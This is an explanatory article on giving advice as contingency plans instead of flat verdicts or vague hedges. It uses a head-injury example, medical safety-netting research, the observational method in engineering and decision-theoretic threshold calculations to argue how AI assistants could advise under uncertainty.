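# Contingency plans instead of single verdicts: how AI advisers can give advice under uncertainty

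## What is a contingency plan, and how does it differ from a verdict or a hedge?

A contingency plan is advice that covers what to do now, what observations would show that this is a mistake, and what to do if one of them turns up. Family doctors give such advice when they send home a patient whose illness they cannot yet identify, and civil engineers do something similar when they dig in ground they cannot see. A verdict, by contrast, is a single recommendation or conclusion without conditions. A hedge is wording that signals doubt ("it might be", "consult a professional") without telling the person what to do about it.

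People now ask AI assistants many questions they would once have taken to a doctor, a surveyor or a knowledgeable friend. These assistants run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and reply in ordinary language. They often have good reason to be unsure, because they know only what the user types and the conversation usually ends before anyone knows how things turned out. Can they give a contingency plan in such cases, and should they? Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where doctors have given and debated this kind of advice for decades.

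### One question, three answers

Suppose an adult in Britain stands up under an open cupboard door and hits their head. An hour later, feeling perfectly well, they ask an AI assistant whether to worry. A verdict might read:

> No, you don't need to worry. If you feel fine an hour later, it was just a bump.

A hedge might read:

> Most knocks to the head are minor, but head injuries can sometimes be serious. You may want to speak to a healthcare professional if you're concerned.

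And a contingency plan might read:

> This is very probably a minor bump, as long as you didn't pass out, you remember everything before and after the knock, you haven't been sick, you hadn't been drinking or taking drugs, you don't take blood thinners, and you've never had a bleeding disorder or brain surgery. If any of that isn't true, go to A&E now and get someone else to drive. Otherwise stay at home, with another adult around until this time tomorrow and a phone nearby. You can sleep. Don't drink alcohol, and don't drive until you feel completely normal. A mild headache, tiredness or poor concentration is normal and should fade within two weeks. Ring 999 if you have a seizure, can't stay awake, get confused, have trouble speaking, seeing or walking, feel weak or numb anywhere, or have blood or clear fluid coming from an ear, or clear fluid from your nose. Go to A&E if you vomit or get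 a bad headache that won't go away. Show this list to whoever is with you, because you may not notice your own confusion. If you feel dizzy, or anything else bothers you, ring 111. If you still have symptoms in two weeks, see your GP.

The warning signs come from two official British sources. One is the NHS's *Head injury and concussion* page, which the health service last reviewed in May 2025. The other is NICE's *Suggested written discharge advice cards* (2023), a set of leaflets from the body that writes clinical guidelines for England and Wales. (999 is the emergency number, 111 the line for urgent advice, A&E the hospital emergency department.)

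The verdict will usually be right, because most head injuries are not serious. In the rare case where it is wrong, the person goes to bed reassured and has no reason to reconsider. The hedge can't be wrong, because the adviser has committed to nothing, but the person still doesn't know whether to go to bed.

### The parts of a plan

The plan opens with the current best judgement, that the problem is very probably minor. Without it, the plan would be only a list of alarming symptoms, and a reader could reasonably conclude that a bleed in the brain was as likely as not. Almond, Mant and Thompson (2009), in *What is safety-netting?*, call unnecessary anxiety an obvious side effect of this kind of advice. They also write that "it is a poor doctor who makes no diagnostic decisions" and hands all the uncertainty to the patient. NICE can print "very unlikely" at the top of its card because a clinician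 has already assessed everyone who receives one. An AI assistant has not examined the patient, so its judgement needs the provisos in the opening paragraph.

The next part of the plan is the default action, which the person should follow unless something changes: stay at home with someone else, near a phone. Without one, someone who knows the danger signs still has to guess whether to sleep, have a glass of wine, or drive to work in the morning.

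A contingency plan should include the expected course, which is easy to leave out because it can seem like padding. NICE lists nine symptoms that are not usually a concern after a head injury, including tiredness, irritability and poor appetite. Someone who doesn't know about them may rush to hospital with one, or may dismiss a real warning sign as just another symptom. People may also make the opposite mistake and assume that they are out of danger because they feel fine early on. The NICE guideline on head injury asks hospitals to mention in their printed advice that some people seem to recover quickly but have problems later.

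A trigger is an observable event or measurement that calls for a named change of action. Many doctors, as Almond and colleagues admit, end a consultation with something vaguer, like "Do come back if you're not better", and nobody really knows what patients take that to mean. The card's test for drowsiness, by contrast, is whether sleepiness lasts more than an hour at a time of day when the person would normally be wide awake, which a flatmate with a clock could check.

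Official sources sometimes disagree about which symptoms call for which action. For vomiting, the NHS page advises calling 111, while the card advises going straight to hospital. For dizziness, the NHS page is stricter, advising a call to 111, while the card lists it as an expected symptom. An adviser who cannot examine the person should probably follow the stricter advice for each symptom, as the plan above does, even though this will lead to some unnecessary calls.

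Each trigger needs its own response and a contact. Someone with a head injury who vomits at two in the morning and has only a list of "warning signs" will have to guess what to do, and may wait for the GP's surgery to open. The NHS page avoids this by listing symptoms under the number to ring. It also includes the instruction not to drive yourself to A&E, a precaution few people would think of at the time.

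The last part is the time limit, the point after which the person should act even if no other trigger has occurred. For lingering symptoms after a head injury, it is two weeks. Without a limit, a dull, persistent headache could last for months without prompting the person to act, because it never becomes bad enough to count as a warning sign. The 24 hours of company is a separate time limit, based fairly directly on medical evidence. According to Almond and colleagues, the risk of an extradural haemorrhage (bleeding between the skull and the brain's outer lining) typically peaks within a few hours of the injury, but such a bleed can still occur 24 hours later.

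### Where the idea comes from

Doctors call this practice safety-netting. They tell patients what to expect, what would be a warning sign, and when and how to seek help again. The name comes from Roger Neighbour, a British general practitioner. His chapter *Checkpoint 4 safety netting predicting skills*, from a book first published in 1987, starts from the view that "general practice is the art of managing uncertainty". A GP will sometimes be wrong, so every working diagnosis needs a back-up process for catching the error. In Neighbour's process, doctors should ask themselves before the patient leaves, "If I'm right, what do I expect to happen?", then how they would know if they were wrong, and what they would do then.

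Most of the plan for the bumped head follows from these questions. Asking what to expect gives the judgement and the expected course. The expected course sets the time limit, since a recovery that should take two weeks but takes longer is itself a sign of error. Asking how the error would show gives the triggers, and asking what to do then gives the responses. The default action is the treatment the doctor has already chosen.

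But Neighbour wrote the questions for the doctor's own use, and the patient is the one who will be present when something goes wrong, so the doctor has to give the patient the answers in a usable form. According to Almond and colleagues, this fails when the doctor doesn't give the advice, the patient doesn't hear or understand it, or it is too vague about what to look for and what to do. *Optimising GPs' communication of advice to facilitate patients' self-care and prompt follow-up* (Friedemann Smith, Lunn and colleagues, 2022) cites research on delayed cancer diagnoses in which patients had felt dismissed at earlier visits, when the GP had not explained what else might be causing the symptom or what to do if it persisted.

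*Development of a tool for coding safety-netting behaviours in primary care*, a study of recorded GP consultations, gives "contingency planning" as another name for safety-netting. The term "safety-netting" has also come to include things like staff training and checking that somebody reads the test results. An AI assistant in a single conversation can only give advice, so findings about a whole clinic's safety net may not apply to it.

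### A crack in the wall

Nothing in the form is peculiar to medicine. Take a homeowner who finds a new, thin crack in a bedroom wall. The verdict would be "that's just plaster" and the hedge would be "it could be structural, so consider having it looked at". A plan would go something like this:

> A crack this thin is usually caused by the house shrinking and swelling with the weather. Leave it for now, but mark both ends in pencil, write the date and width next to it, and check it every month. If it keeps growing, passes 5 mm anywhere, or passes 3 mm (about the thickness of a pound coin) and is wider at one end, call a surveyor and check whether your insurance covers subsidence. Do the same if doors start sticking or a floor starts to slope for no reason you can find. If nothing has changed in a year, fill the crack and paint over it.

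The width limits and the coin come from Mid Suffolk District Council's *Cracks and Structural Issues* (2025), a draft fact sheet for residents of its housing. The council took its categories from the Building Research Establishment, which had assessed 130 properties with subsidence, the sinking of the ground under a house. Pool writes in *Assessing cracks in houses* that cracks up to 5 mm generally need only redecoration, though a crack that is widening may belong in a more serious category. RICS, the surveyors' professional body, is slightly more cautious about width and says there is rarely cause for real concern unless cracks appear suddenly and exceed 3 mm. It also warns that monitoring may take 12 months.

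The time limit has a different purpose in this plan. The patient sees a doctor if the headache lasts two weeks, whereas the homeowner can stop checking the crack after a year without movement. Reacting late is also more dangerous for the patient. Anyone can measure the crack again next month, but a bleed in the head may leave only a few hours to act and may impair the person who is supposed to notice it.

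Engineers had worked out a formal version of this well before Neighbour. Ralph Peck, an American specialist in soil mechanics, described what he called the observational method in a 1969 lecture. According to the Institution of Civil Engineers' *What is the observational method?*, Peck argued that designers who cannot know the ground in advance tend either to build in a large margin of safety, which he thought wasteful, or to trust their experience of similar sites, which he thought dangerous. He wanted them to start building and change the design as they learned more about the ground.

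*The Observational Method*, a 2026 conference paper by O'Brien, Liew and colleagues, reprints his eight steps. The engineer assesses the most probable conditions and the most unfavourable ones conceivable, then designs for the probable ones. Next, the engineer picks quantities to measure during construction, such as the movement of a retaining wall, and calculates the readings to expect in both cases. The engineer also selects a response in advance for every foreseeable significant departure from the expected readings. Measurement begins when building starts. The method is like Neighbour's scheme, but adds calculated readings and a paid crew to watch the instruments. O'Brien and colleagues rule it out where the ground could collapse suddenly. The risk of sudden collapse is one of several conditions that decide whether a plan is better than a verdict.

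### What a contingency plan is not

A clarifying question asks for facts the user already has, whereas a trigger concerns something nobody knows yet. "Have you vomited?" is a clarifying question, and "if you vomit tonight, go to A&E" is a trigger. NICE gives telephone advice services a list of reasons to send a caller to hospital, including a blackout, a gap in memory, past brain surgery, most blood-thinning drugs and current intoxication. The caller can say immediately whether any of these apply, so an assistant that can hold a conversation should ask. The plan above includes them in its opening conditions instead, which makes it long and leaves the reader to work out which ones apply.

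A list of possibilities ("a bruise, a concussion or, rarely, a bleed") may be accurate and still not help the person decide what to do. A disclaimer such as "I'm not a doctor" is about the adviser, not the head injury. A contingency plan can include either, but neither is a substitute for the plan.

A numerical probability is a more serious rival, because a good one carries real information. The usual test of such numbers is calibration, meaning agreement between stated confidence and how often the statement proves right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the exact condition. Let $C$ be the stated confidence, and let $Z$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Confidence is then perfectly calibrated when

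$$\Pr(Z=1 \mid C) = C$$

so that, for instance, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

The same paper points out that a model that attaches its overall accuracy to every answer has no calibration error, even though its stated confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose 1,000 people with bumped heads ask for advice and ten of them have a slow bleed. An adviser who tells them all "99% likely to be fine" is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the ten. Triggers can begin to separate those ten from the other 990 as the night goes on, because confusion and vomiting are more common in people who are bleeding.

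In practice, the numbers are also less reliable than that. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models are overconfident on average, and more so on hard tasks. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Better calibration would improve a plan's opening judgement, but the person would still need to know what to do if something changed at two in the morning.

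Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Undertriage is advising less urgent care than the case warrants, and overtriage is advising more. To count these errors, researchers have to compare the advice with the patient's later outcome or with an expert's judgement. *Validation of the Gothenburg obstetric triage system*, for example, counts a patient as undertriaged if staff placed her in a non-urgent category and her outcome showed that she had needed urgent care. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a 2026 systematic review, reports undertriage rates between 2% and 17.2% and overtriage rates between 8% and 29%. The study with the lowest undertriage rate may have used a stricter definition, which would explain part of the range.

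Telling someone "you're fine" risks undertriage, and telling everyone to "see a professional" produces overtriage. A contingency plan lets the adviser start at a low level of urgency and raise it if new facts warrant it. But the adviser is no longer there when that happens, so the plan depends on follow-through, the probability that a person who meets a trigger does what the plan says.

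## When is a conditional plan better than a single answer?

An adviser can estimate how much follow-through a plan needs, and whether the plan is worth giving, by assigning a rough number to how bad each possible outcome would be. The method comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, and the arithmetic is simple.

### Going now or staying home

Suppose someone has a symptom that is usually harmless but has a probability $p$ of coming from a serious illness. Going for care now averts the harm from the illness, but the journey, the wait and the lost evening count as a loss of 1. An untreated serious illness counts as a loss of 100. These numbers are illustrative, and only their ratio matters, with a missed illness being as bad as a hundred wasted trips.

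The expected loss of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's loss times its probability. Going now has an expected loss of 1 for everybody. Staying home has an expected loss of $100p$, so the two choices break even at $p = 1\%$. At $p = 2\%$, staying home has an expected loss of 2 and going is better, even though 98 of every 100 people who go will turn out to be fine.

Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, give the general formula for this break-even probability:

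$$p^* = \frac{1}{1+r}$$

Here $r$ is the extra loss from under-acting divided by the extra loss from over-acting. A seriously ill person who stays home loses 100 instead of 1, a difference of 99, and a healthy person who goes loses 1 instead of nothing. So $r$ is 99 and $p^*$ is 1%.

Few people can put a number on the harm of a missed illness, so Nixon and colleagues rearrange the formula to find how many times worse under-acting would have to be than acting needlessly to justify acting. Given $p$, the ratio is $(1-p)/p$. In one of their hypothetical cases, a hospital happens to find bacteria in the urine of a healthy 40-year-old woman, who has about a 6% chance of developing symptoms. Antibiotics would make sense only if leaving her untreated were about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. They doubt that it is, and recommend waiting and reassessing her if symptoms appear. This recommendation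 is already a contingency plan, although the formula compares only treating and not treating.

### Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) considers a doctor who can withhold treatment, treat immediately, or run a test and let the result decide. The choice depends on the probability that the patient has the disease. Below a "testing" threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing. Above a higher "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. The test is worth doing only if the probability falls between the two. The thresholds depend on how reliable and risky the test is and on the benefits and risks of the treatment.

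A test is useful only if its result could change the decision. A National Academies text illustrates this with an exercise test for heart disease. An abnormal result puts the probability of disease at 98%, and a normal one leaves it at 76%. A doctor who would treat at 76% has no reason to order the test.

de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, write the thresholds out. Let $B$ be the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and $H$ the net harm of treating someone who isn't. Sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of ill people who test positive, and specificity, $Sp$, is the share of healthy people who test negative. Then

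$$p_{\text{test}} = \frac{(1-Sp)H}{(1-Sp)H + Se\,B} \qquad p_{\text{treat}} = \frac{Sp\,H}{Sp\,H + (1-Se)B}$$

A trigger is a kind of test that people do on themselves at home. Suppose it appears in 90% of serious cases and 10% of harmless ones, so $Se$ and $Sp$ are both 0.9. With $B = 99$ and $H = 1$, the thresholds are 0.11% and 8.3%. But these formulas assume that the result arrives at once and that somebody acts on it, whereas a trigger may take all night to appear and the person may then ignore it.

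### The cost of a plan

To allow for delay, suppose that late treatment adds 10 to the cost, so a serious case that reaches care late costs 11. Let $a$ be follow-through. The expected cost of the plan "stay home, but go if the trigger appears" is

$$p\,[\,0.9a(11) + (1-0.9a)100\,] + (1-p)(0.1a)$$

The first bracket covers people with serious cases. A fraction $0.9a$ of them see the trigger and act on it, and the rest suffer the full loss. The last term is the loss from false alarms.

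Among 1,000 people with $p = 2\%$ and perfect follow-through, 20 are seriously ill. The trigger appears in 18 of them, who go late, for a combined loss of 198. The other two never see it and stay home, for a loss of 200. Another 98 people go because of a false alarm, for a loss of 98. The total loss is 496, or about 0.50 per person, compared with 1 if everybody goes now and 2 if everybody stays home without a plan.

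The plan avoids 884 trips, but it misses two people whom going now would have saved. Anyone who thinks this is a bad trade disagrees with the assumption that a missed illness is as bad as 100 trips. At $p = 2\%$, going now becomes better if a missed illness is worse than about 350 trips.

With perfect follow-through, the plan is the best choice when $p$ is between roughly $0.12\%$ and $4.5\%$. Delay lowers the upper limit from 8.3% and hardly changes the lower one. The range also depends on the person. If the trip counts as a loss of 5 instead of 1, perhaps because small children are asleep and the hospital is an hour away, the range is about 0.65% to 20%.

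At $p = 2\%$ the cost of the plan simplifies to $2 - 1.504a$, so the plan is worse than going now if follow-through is below about 66%. A later section covers the evidence on whether real people reach 66%. But the comparison is a bit unfair to the plan, because it assumes that everyone told to go now goes. If only 80% do, the plan needs about 53% follow-through to break even.

The model also assumes that people told to stay home never return unprompted, so it understates how well the single verdict performs. Plenty of people would go to hospital with a severe headache even if nobody had mentioned headaches, and the plan's benefit is only what it adds to what people would do without it. If half of those who meet the trigger would go anyway, the loss from staying home is about 1.25 instead of 2, and a plan with perfect follow-through reduces that loss by 0.75 instead of 1.5.

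Treating triggers as yes-or-no is another simplification, and it makes the plan look slightly worse than it is. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that treating tests this way in threshold models leads to too little testing, because many tests give a graded result and the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. Triggers are often graded too. A headache can be mild or terrible, and an adviser who is more worried to begin with should choose a milder headache as the trigger.

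Doctors' own judgements can be very different from such calculations. De Rooij and colleagues report that calculated thresholds for treating one form of tuberculosis are around 2–3%, while most doctors say they would not treat below 20–50%. This may be because doctors feel worse about harm they cause than about harm they allow. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) suggests that people also value benefits and harms differently, and adds a term for the patient's own preferences. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, and it is more useful to see which assumptions most affect the answer.

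### What is it worth to find out later?

The value of information is how much it lowers the expected cost of the best available choice. At $p = 2\%$, the best choice without later information is to go now, at a cost of 1. The plan costs 0.50, so the chance to see whether the trigger appears is worth 0.50. It would be worth 0.68 if the person could check for the trigger immediately, so waiting reduces its value by 0.18.

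Behind this is a theorem that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1967. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, summarise it as "look before you leap if looking is free". Write $u(d,s)$ for how good it is to take action $d$ in situation $s$, and let $o$ stand for what one might observe. Then

$$\sum_o \max_d \sum_s \Pr(s,o)\,u(d,s) \;\ge\; \max_d \sum_o \sum_s \Pr(s,o)\,u(d,s)$$

On the left, the person picks the best action for each observation, while on the right they pick one action for all observations. The left side can't be smaller, because the person can still pick the same action every time.

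A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation. With one trigger and two actions, there are four policies: always go, always stay, go only if the trigger appears, and go only if it doesn't. The first two are single verdicts. So an adviser who can choose any policy can always do at least as well, in expectation, as one who can only give verdicts, as long as adding the condition has no drawback. In the illness example, the person has to wait for the trigger, and that delay is why the plan sometimes does worse than a single verdict.

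Ahmed and Salow think Good's theorem is less obvious than it looks. They imagine someone who glances at an unmarked clock with 60 positions and can tell where the hand points only to within one position either side. If the hand is on an odd number, the glance leaves one odd and two even possibilities, so it favours the wrong answer to "odd or even?". Someone betting on that question would do better not to look. Ahmed and Salow therefore defend a weaker principle, that one should make an act depend on the answer to a question whenever one can do so freely. Looking first and then deciding is one way to do that, but it goes wrong when the person will misread the evidence or will want something different by then. This seems like a good reason to decide in advance how to respond to each trigger.

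Economists describe the same gain as the value of keeping an option open. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of deciding whether to clear a forest for farmland. Clearing it is irreversible, and nobody yet knows how valuable the forest is. Keeping it yields 320 if it turns out to be very valuable and 60 if not, while clearing it later yields 140 either way. Someone who waits to find out can keep the forest in the first case and clear it in the second. Quasi-option value is how much more they can expect to gain by waiting than by committing now to the better of the two options. In the illness example, it is the same 0.50.

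*A Real Options Approach to Watchful Waiting* (Driffield and Smith, 2007) applies this idea to patients whom doctors monitor instead of treating, because waiting preserves the option to start treatment later. The gain from waiting may be small, and there is none if nothing will be learned in the meantime. The OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which this gain mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth.

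### When a verdict is better

The table keeps $p$ at 2% and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value in the example | Going now beats the plan if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of late treatment | 10 | above 38 |
| Serious cases that show the trigger | 90% | below 62% |
| Harmless cases that show the trigger | 10% | above 61% |
| Follow-through | 100% | below 66% |

When harm is fast or irreversible, treating late does far more harm and the adviser should say "go now". De Rooij and colleagues describe a study that presented participants with hypothetical patients who had HIV, asked whether they would test, treat or do neither, and worked out thresholds from the answers. For a stable inpatient with possible tuberculosis, testing first made sense at any probability from 8.2% to 97%. For an unstable inpatient, the range was 0.08% to 23%, so treatment without a test made sense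 above 23% rather than only above 97%. Similarly, someone who asks whether to wire a deposit to a landlord they have never met needs to hear "don't send it yet", because the money will be gone by the time the landlord stops replying.

A plan also fails if the trigger comes too late or is hard to see. By the time someone who has eaten a death cap mushroom feels ill, the poison may already be damaging the liver, so "eat it and see a doctor if you feel sick" would be terrible advice. False alarms matter much less in this example. The plan would remain better than going now until the trigger appeared in six out of ten harmless cases, because each false alarm leads to only one unnecessary trip. An adviser who is unsure whether to include a warning sign should therefore usually include it, though a very long list might make people less likely to act on any of it.

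Low follow-through is a reason to say "go now" instead of giving a plan. At $p = 2\%$, it is never a reason to say only "you're fine". Even a plan that one person in ten follows is better than no plan. Follow-through matters most among the seriously ill. Even if everyone with a harmless problem follows the plan, about 69% of the seriously ill must also follow it for the plan to be better than "go now", and they may be the least able to do so.

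*Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019) describes a case with the same structure, which philosophers have long disputed. Professor Procrastinate is asked to review a student's paper. Agreeing and then doing the review is best for the student. Declining is second best, because the student will ask someone else. Agreeing and then not doing it is worst, and that is what would happen if Procrastinate agreed. Possibilists hold that the professor ought to agree, since agreeing is part of the best available course of action. Actualists hold that the professor ought to decline. The options in the illness example rank the same way, since a plan that people follow costs 0.50, going now costs 1 and a plan that people ignore costs 2. Whichever side is right about Procrastinate's obligations, an adviser who wants the best result for someone else should go by what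 that person is likely to do. If follow-through is poor, the adviser can recommend going now or try to write a plan that people are more likely to follow.

A conditional plan isn't worth reading when the stakes are trivial. Someone who asks which of two brands of rice to buy usually doesn't want to know what would change the answer. If the stakes in the example were a hundredth as large, the plan would save 0.005 of a trip.

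The last reason for a verdict is near certainty, but how certain the adviser must be depends on how bad the possible outcomes are. In the example, an adviser should simply tell someone to stay home only if the chance of serious illness is below about one in 800, and simply tell them to go if it is above about one in 22, even though the illness is still very unlikely at that point. So "go now" doesn't mean "you are probably ill", and it would help if the adviser said so.

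### Which doubts can only time resolve?

A plan makes sense only for uncertainty that the adviser can't remove on the spot. Engineers and statisticians usually divide uncertainty into two kinds, epistemic and aleatory. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. Different modelers can therefore classify the same uncertainty differently. A National Academies panel on earthquake hazard agreed that the classification depends on the model, and *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* compares the two categories to clouds whose edges disappear up close.

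It helps an adviser to ask who could resolve the uncertainty, and when. A better model might give a more accurate estimate of how often a given symptom means a serious illness, and a clarifying question can bring out what the user already knows. But the adviser and the user can only find out whether a plan's trigger occurs by waiting.

*Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, uses the term "underspecification uncertainty" for doubt caused by something the user left out, and recommends follow-up questions to reduce it. But every question takes some of the user's time. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes that an assistant should work out how much the answer to each possible question would improve the expected result of its decision, subtract a penalty for the burden of asking, and ask the question with the highest net value, if that value is positive.

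The same rule works in the illness example. Suppose one person in ten has a risk factor that raises $p$ to 11%, and $p$ is 1% for everyone else, which keeps the average at 2%. If the assistant doesn't ask about the risk factor, it gives everyone the plan, with an average loss of 0.50. If it asks first, it can send the high-risk people to hospital, at a loss of 1 each, and give the plan to the other nine in ten, who still need it, at a loss of about 0.30 each. The average loss falls to 0.37. Asking therefore saves about an eighth of a trip to hospital per person, which is surely more than the bother of answering.

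### Would more accurate AI make plans unnecessary?

Contingency plans may remain useful even as AI assistants improve, because an adviser's lack of knowledge may not be the only reason to give one. If it were, assistants would need these plans less and less, and eventually they could just give the right answer.

*Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) sets out how far this can go. The paper is about forecasting series of data over time, but the mathematics applies to any prediction. It scores forecasts by log loss, a penalty that grows as the forecaster gives less probability to what actually happens. The expected penalty has two parts:

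$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] = H(Y \mid I) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^\star \,\|\, q)\big]$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome and $I$ is the information the forecaster has. $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty that remains even if the forecaster uses that information perfectly. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the actual forecast $q$ is from the best possible one, $p^\star$. A better model can reduce only $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, because reducing $H$ requires more information.

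For a person with a 2% chance of serious illness and nothing further to go on, the part of the expected loss that no model can remove is about 0.14 bits. Learning whether the trigger has appeared cuts it to about 0.09 bits on average. A more intelligent assistant couldn't supply that information at nine in the evening if the symptom hadn't started yet and nothing the user could say would predict it. *On the Limits of Prediction* (2026) adds that a method can have a high loss and still be close to optimal. An assistant that often can't tell who is ill may therefore already be doing about as well as anyone could with what the user has typed.

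But the objection is partly right. Better models should replace some plans with verdicts, because what the user types may contain more information than today's advisers extract. Suppose a better model could divide the 1,000 people into 900 with a 0.1% chance of serious illness and 100 with a 19.1% chance. It should then tell the 900 to stay home and the 100 to go now, and nobody would need a plan. The average loss would be 0.19, compared with 0.50 for the plan.

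The model would have to be right about the probabilities, though. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that AI agents tend to be overconfident. An assistant that estimates $p$ at 0.1% when it is really 2% will tell people to stay home, which has an expected cost of 2, compared with 0.50 for a plan.

AI could also get more information instead of making better use of what it has. An assistant with access to someone's smartwatch could monitor their heart rate overnight and wake them if something looked wrong. That would still be a contingency plan, but software, rather than a flatmate, would check for the trigger. The person would still have to go to hospital.

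## What do doctors tell patients about when to come back?

Unlike the patient in the illness example, real patients often go home without knowing exactly which symptom to look for and what to do about it. Researchers have recorded GPs giving advice about when to come back, asked hospital doctors to role-play giving it, and interviewed people who received it.

### What doctors think they should say

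Almond and colleagues found very little evidence on the subject in 2009, so they asked other doctors. Academic GPs drafted seven recommendations about acutely ill children, and 41 GPs, paediatricians and emergency consultants in Oxford rated them. After two rounds, five of the seven had reached consensus, meaning that at least 75% of ratings were at the same end of a nine-point scale. Almond and colleagues saw no reason the advice wouldn't suit adults too.

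They considered safety-netting mandatory when the diagnosis is uncertain and could be something serious, especially something that gets worse quickly. They said the same of patients whose age or other illnesses put them at higher risk. They also included illnesses with dangerous complications, such as dehydration from gastroenteritis, so a doctor may need a contingency plan even when certain of the diagnosis.

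According to the consensus, the doctor should admit any uncertainty about the diagnosis and tell the patient exactly what to look out for and how and where to get help. If the likely course of the illness is known, the doctor should describe that too, and add that anyone who is worried shouldn't wait. This covers most of a contingency plan. It leaves out the default action, presumably because the doctor has already covered that when discussing treatment.

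The details were harder to agree on. The Oxford doctors disagreed, for example, about whether parents of a child with a chest infection should measure the child's breathing rate or just look for signs that breathing is an effort. Almond and colleagues found useful research on the time course of only three conditions. One was meningococcal disease, which is extremely unlikely if the child has been ill for more than 48 hours.

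For many other conditions, a doctor who sets a time limit is partly guessing, though a rough limit is probably still better than none. Evans, Macartney and colleagues (2019), in *How do GPs and patients share the responsibility for cancer safety netting*, interviewed 25 GPs and 23 patients in Oxfordshire. One GP set a limit of six weeks from when back pain started, and admitted that there was "no great science behind that".

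### What GPs say in the consulting room

In *Safety netting in routine primary care consultations*, Edwards, Ridd and colleagues (2019) analysed recordings (nearly all video) of 318 appointments with 23 GPs in the west of England. The doctors and patients knew they were being recorded, but not that anyone would study this kind of advice. The researchers counted only conditional advice ("if this happens, do that"), so they excluded booked reviews, which would go ahead whatever happened.

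The GPs gave conditional advice in 64.5% of appointments, but for only 46.3% of the 555 problems that patients raised. One GP gave it for 18% of problems and another for 90%. The GPs often planned a follow-up instead, and only 16% of problems had neither. The count is generous in that if a GP ended a long appointment with "any problems, let me know", the researchers counted this as advice for every problem raised in it.

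Of the 390 pieces of advice, 47% named something specific, such as coughing up blood. Only 17% gave a fixed period, and 78% gave no timescale. GPs were more specific when discussing treatment than when wrapping up, when 90 of 123 pieces of advice were generic. They also gave advice for 57% of the problems they dealt with first, compared with 32% of later ones. Both patterns look like the result of GPs running out of time. If so, an AI assistant has less reason to give generic advice or leave it out, although its reader may lose patience with a longer answer.

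Patients usually replied "OK" or something similar, and rarely asked a question. One patient responded to "Any problems, then you know where we are" with "Don't say things like that."

*Safety-netting communication during telephone consultations* (Edwards, Caddick and colleagues, 2026) did the same for 96 phone calls from 2023 and 2024. GPs gave advice in 60% of the calls, and 30% of the advice included a fixed period. That is better than the earlier 17%, though the sample is small and the GPs were different. The researchers also asked patients afterwards whether the clinician had said what to do if the problem didn't improve or got worse. Of the 55 respondents who had received such advice, 38 said yes, but so did 13 of the 35 who had received none. Some of the 38 may therefore have assumed they were told rather than remembered it.

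Only four of the 96 calls led to anything in writing. Edwards and colleagues suggest that AI could help by turning a doctor's notes into a summary for the patient, or by reminding a doctor who has forgotten to give the advice. A chatbot's advice is usually in writing already, so the person can at least reread it later.

Night and weekend services seem to give conditional advice more often. Edwards, Finnikin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety-netting advice documentation out-of-hours*, found it in 78% of 1,886 patient records from Birmingham. But when clinicians told patients to seek help if symptoms persisted, they recorded how long that meant in only one case in five. Seventy records included "safety-netted" or a similar phrase, which is of little use to the next doctor. Clinicians also recorded advice much less often for psychological problems (52%) than for respiratory ones (86%). Perhaps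 it is harder to name a trigger for seeking help with low mood than with a chest infection, and an AI assistant would have the same difficulty.

### Thirty-six doctors and the same three patients

The patients in these recordings all differed, so some of the variation between doctors may have been reasonable. In *Role of communicating diagnostic uncertainty in the safety-netting process*, Cox, Hatfield and Fritz (2024) avoided this problem by giving every doctor the same written cases. They recruited 36 doctors from five English hospitals, ranging from newly qualified doctors to consultants. Each doctor read the cases and then told an interviewer what they would say to a typical patient.

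One patient was a 30-year-old man with a severe headache that had developed over about ten minutes. His brain scan was normal, and the doctor was about to send him home without a lumbar puncture, which is better than a scan at detecting a small bleed. Another was a 45-year-old man who cycled ten miles a day and had just experienced half an hour of chest pain. His tests were normal, but there was a small chance of angina. The last was a 40-year-old man with three years of bowel trouble. He probably had irritable bowel syndrome, but the doctor couldn't completely rule out inflammatory bowel disease or cancer.

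The 36 doctors and three cases made 108 encounters, and the doctors gave safety-netting advice in 78 of them. Nearly all of them gave it for the chest pain (32 of 36) and most for the headache (29), but fewer than half for the bowel trouble (17). What they said varied a good deal:

| What the doctor said | Out of 78 |
|---|---|
| Named at least one specific symptom | 68 |
| Said whom to contact | 60 |
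| Said openly that the diagnosis could be wrong | 14 |
| Told the patient to act immediately if the symptom appeared | 9 |
| Gave a fixed period | 1 |
| Gave no timescale | 67 |

The one doctor who gave a fixed period expected the headache to go "within the next day or two" and suggested seeing a GP if it didn't. The others left the man to decide how long to wait if the headache got neither better nor worse. The doctors also disagreed about where to send people. For the chest pain, one said "pop to your GP if you are concerned", while another said that if the pains didn't subside, "you should really be phoning an ambulance".

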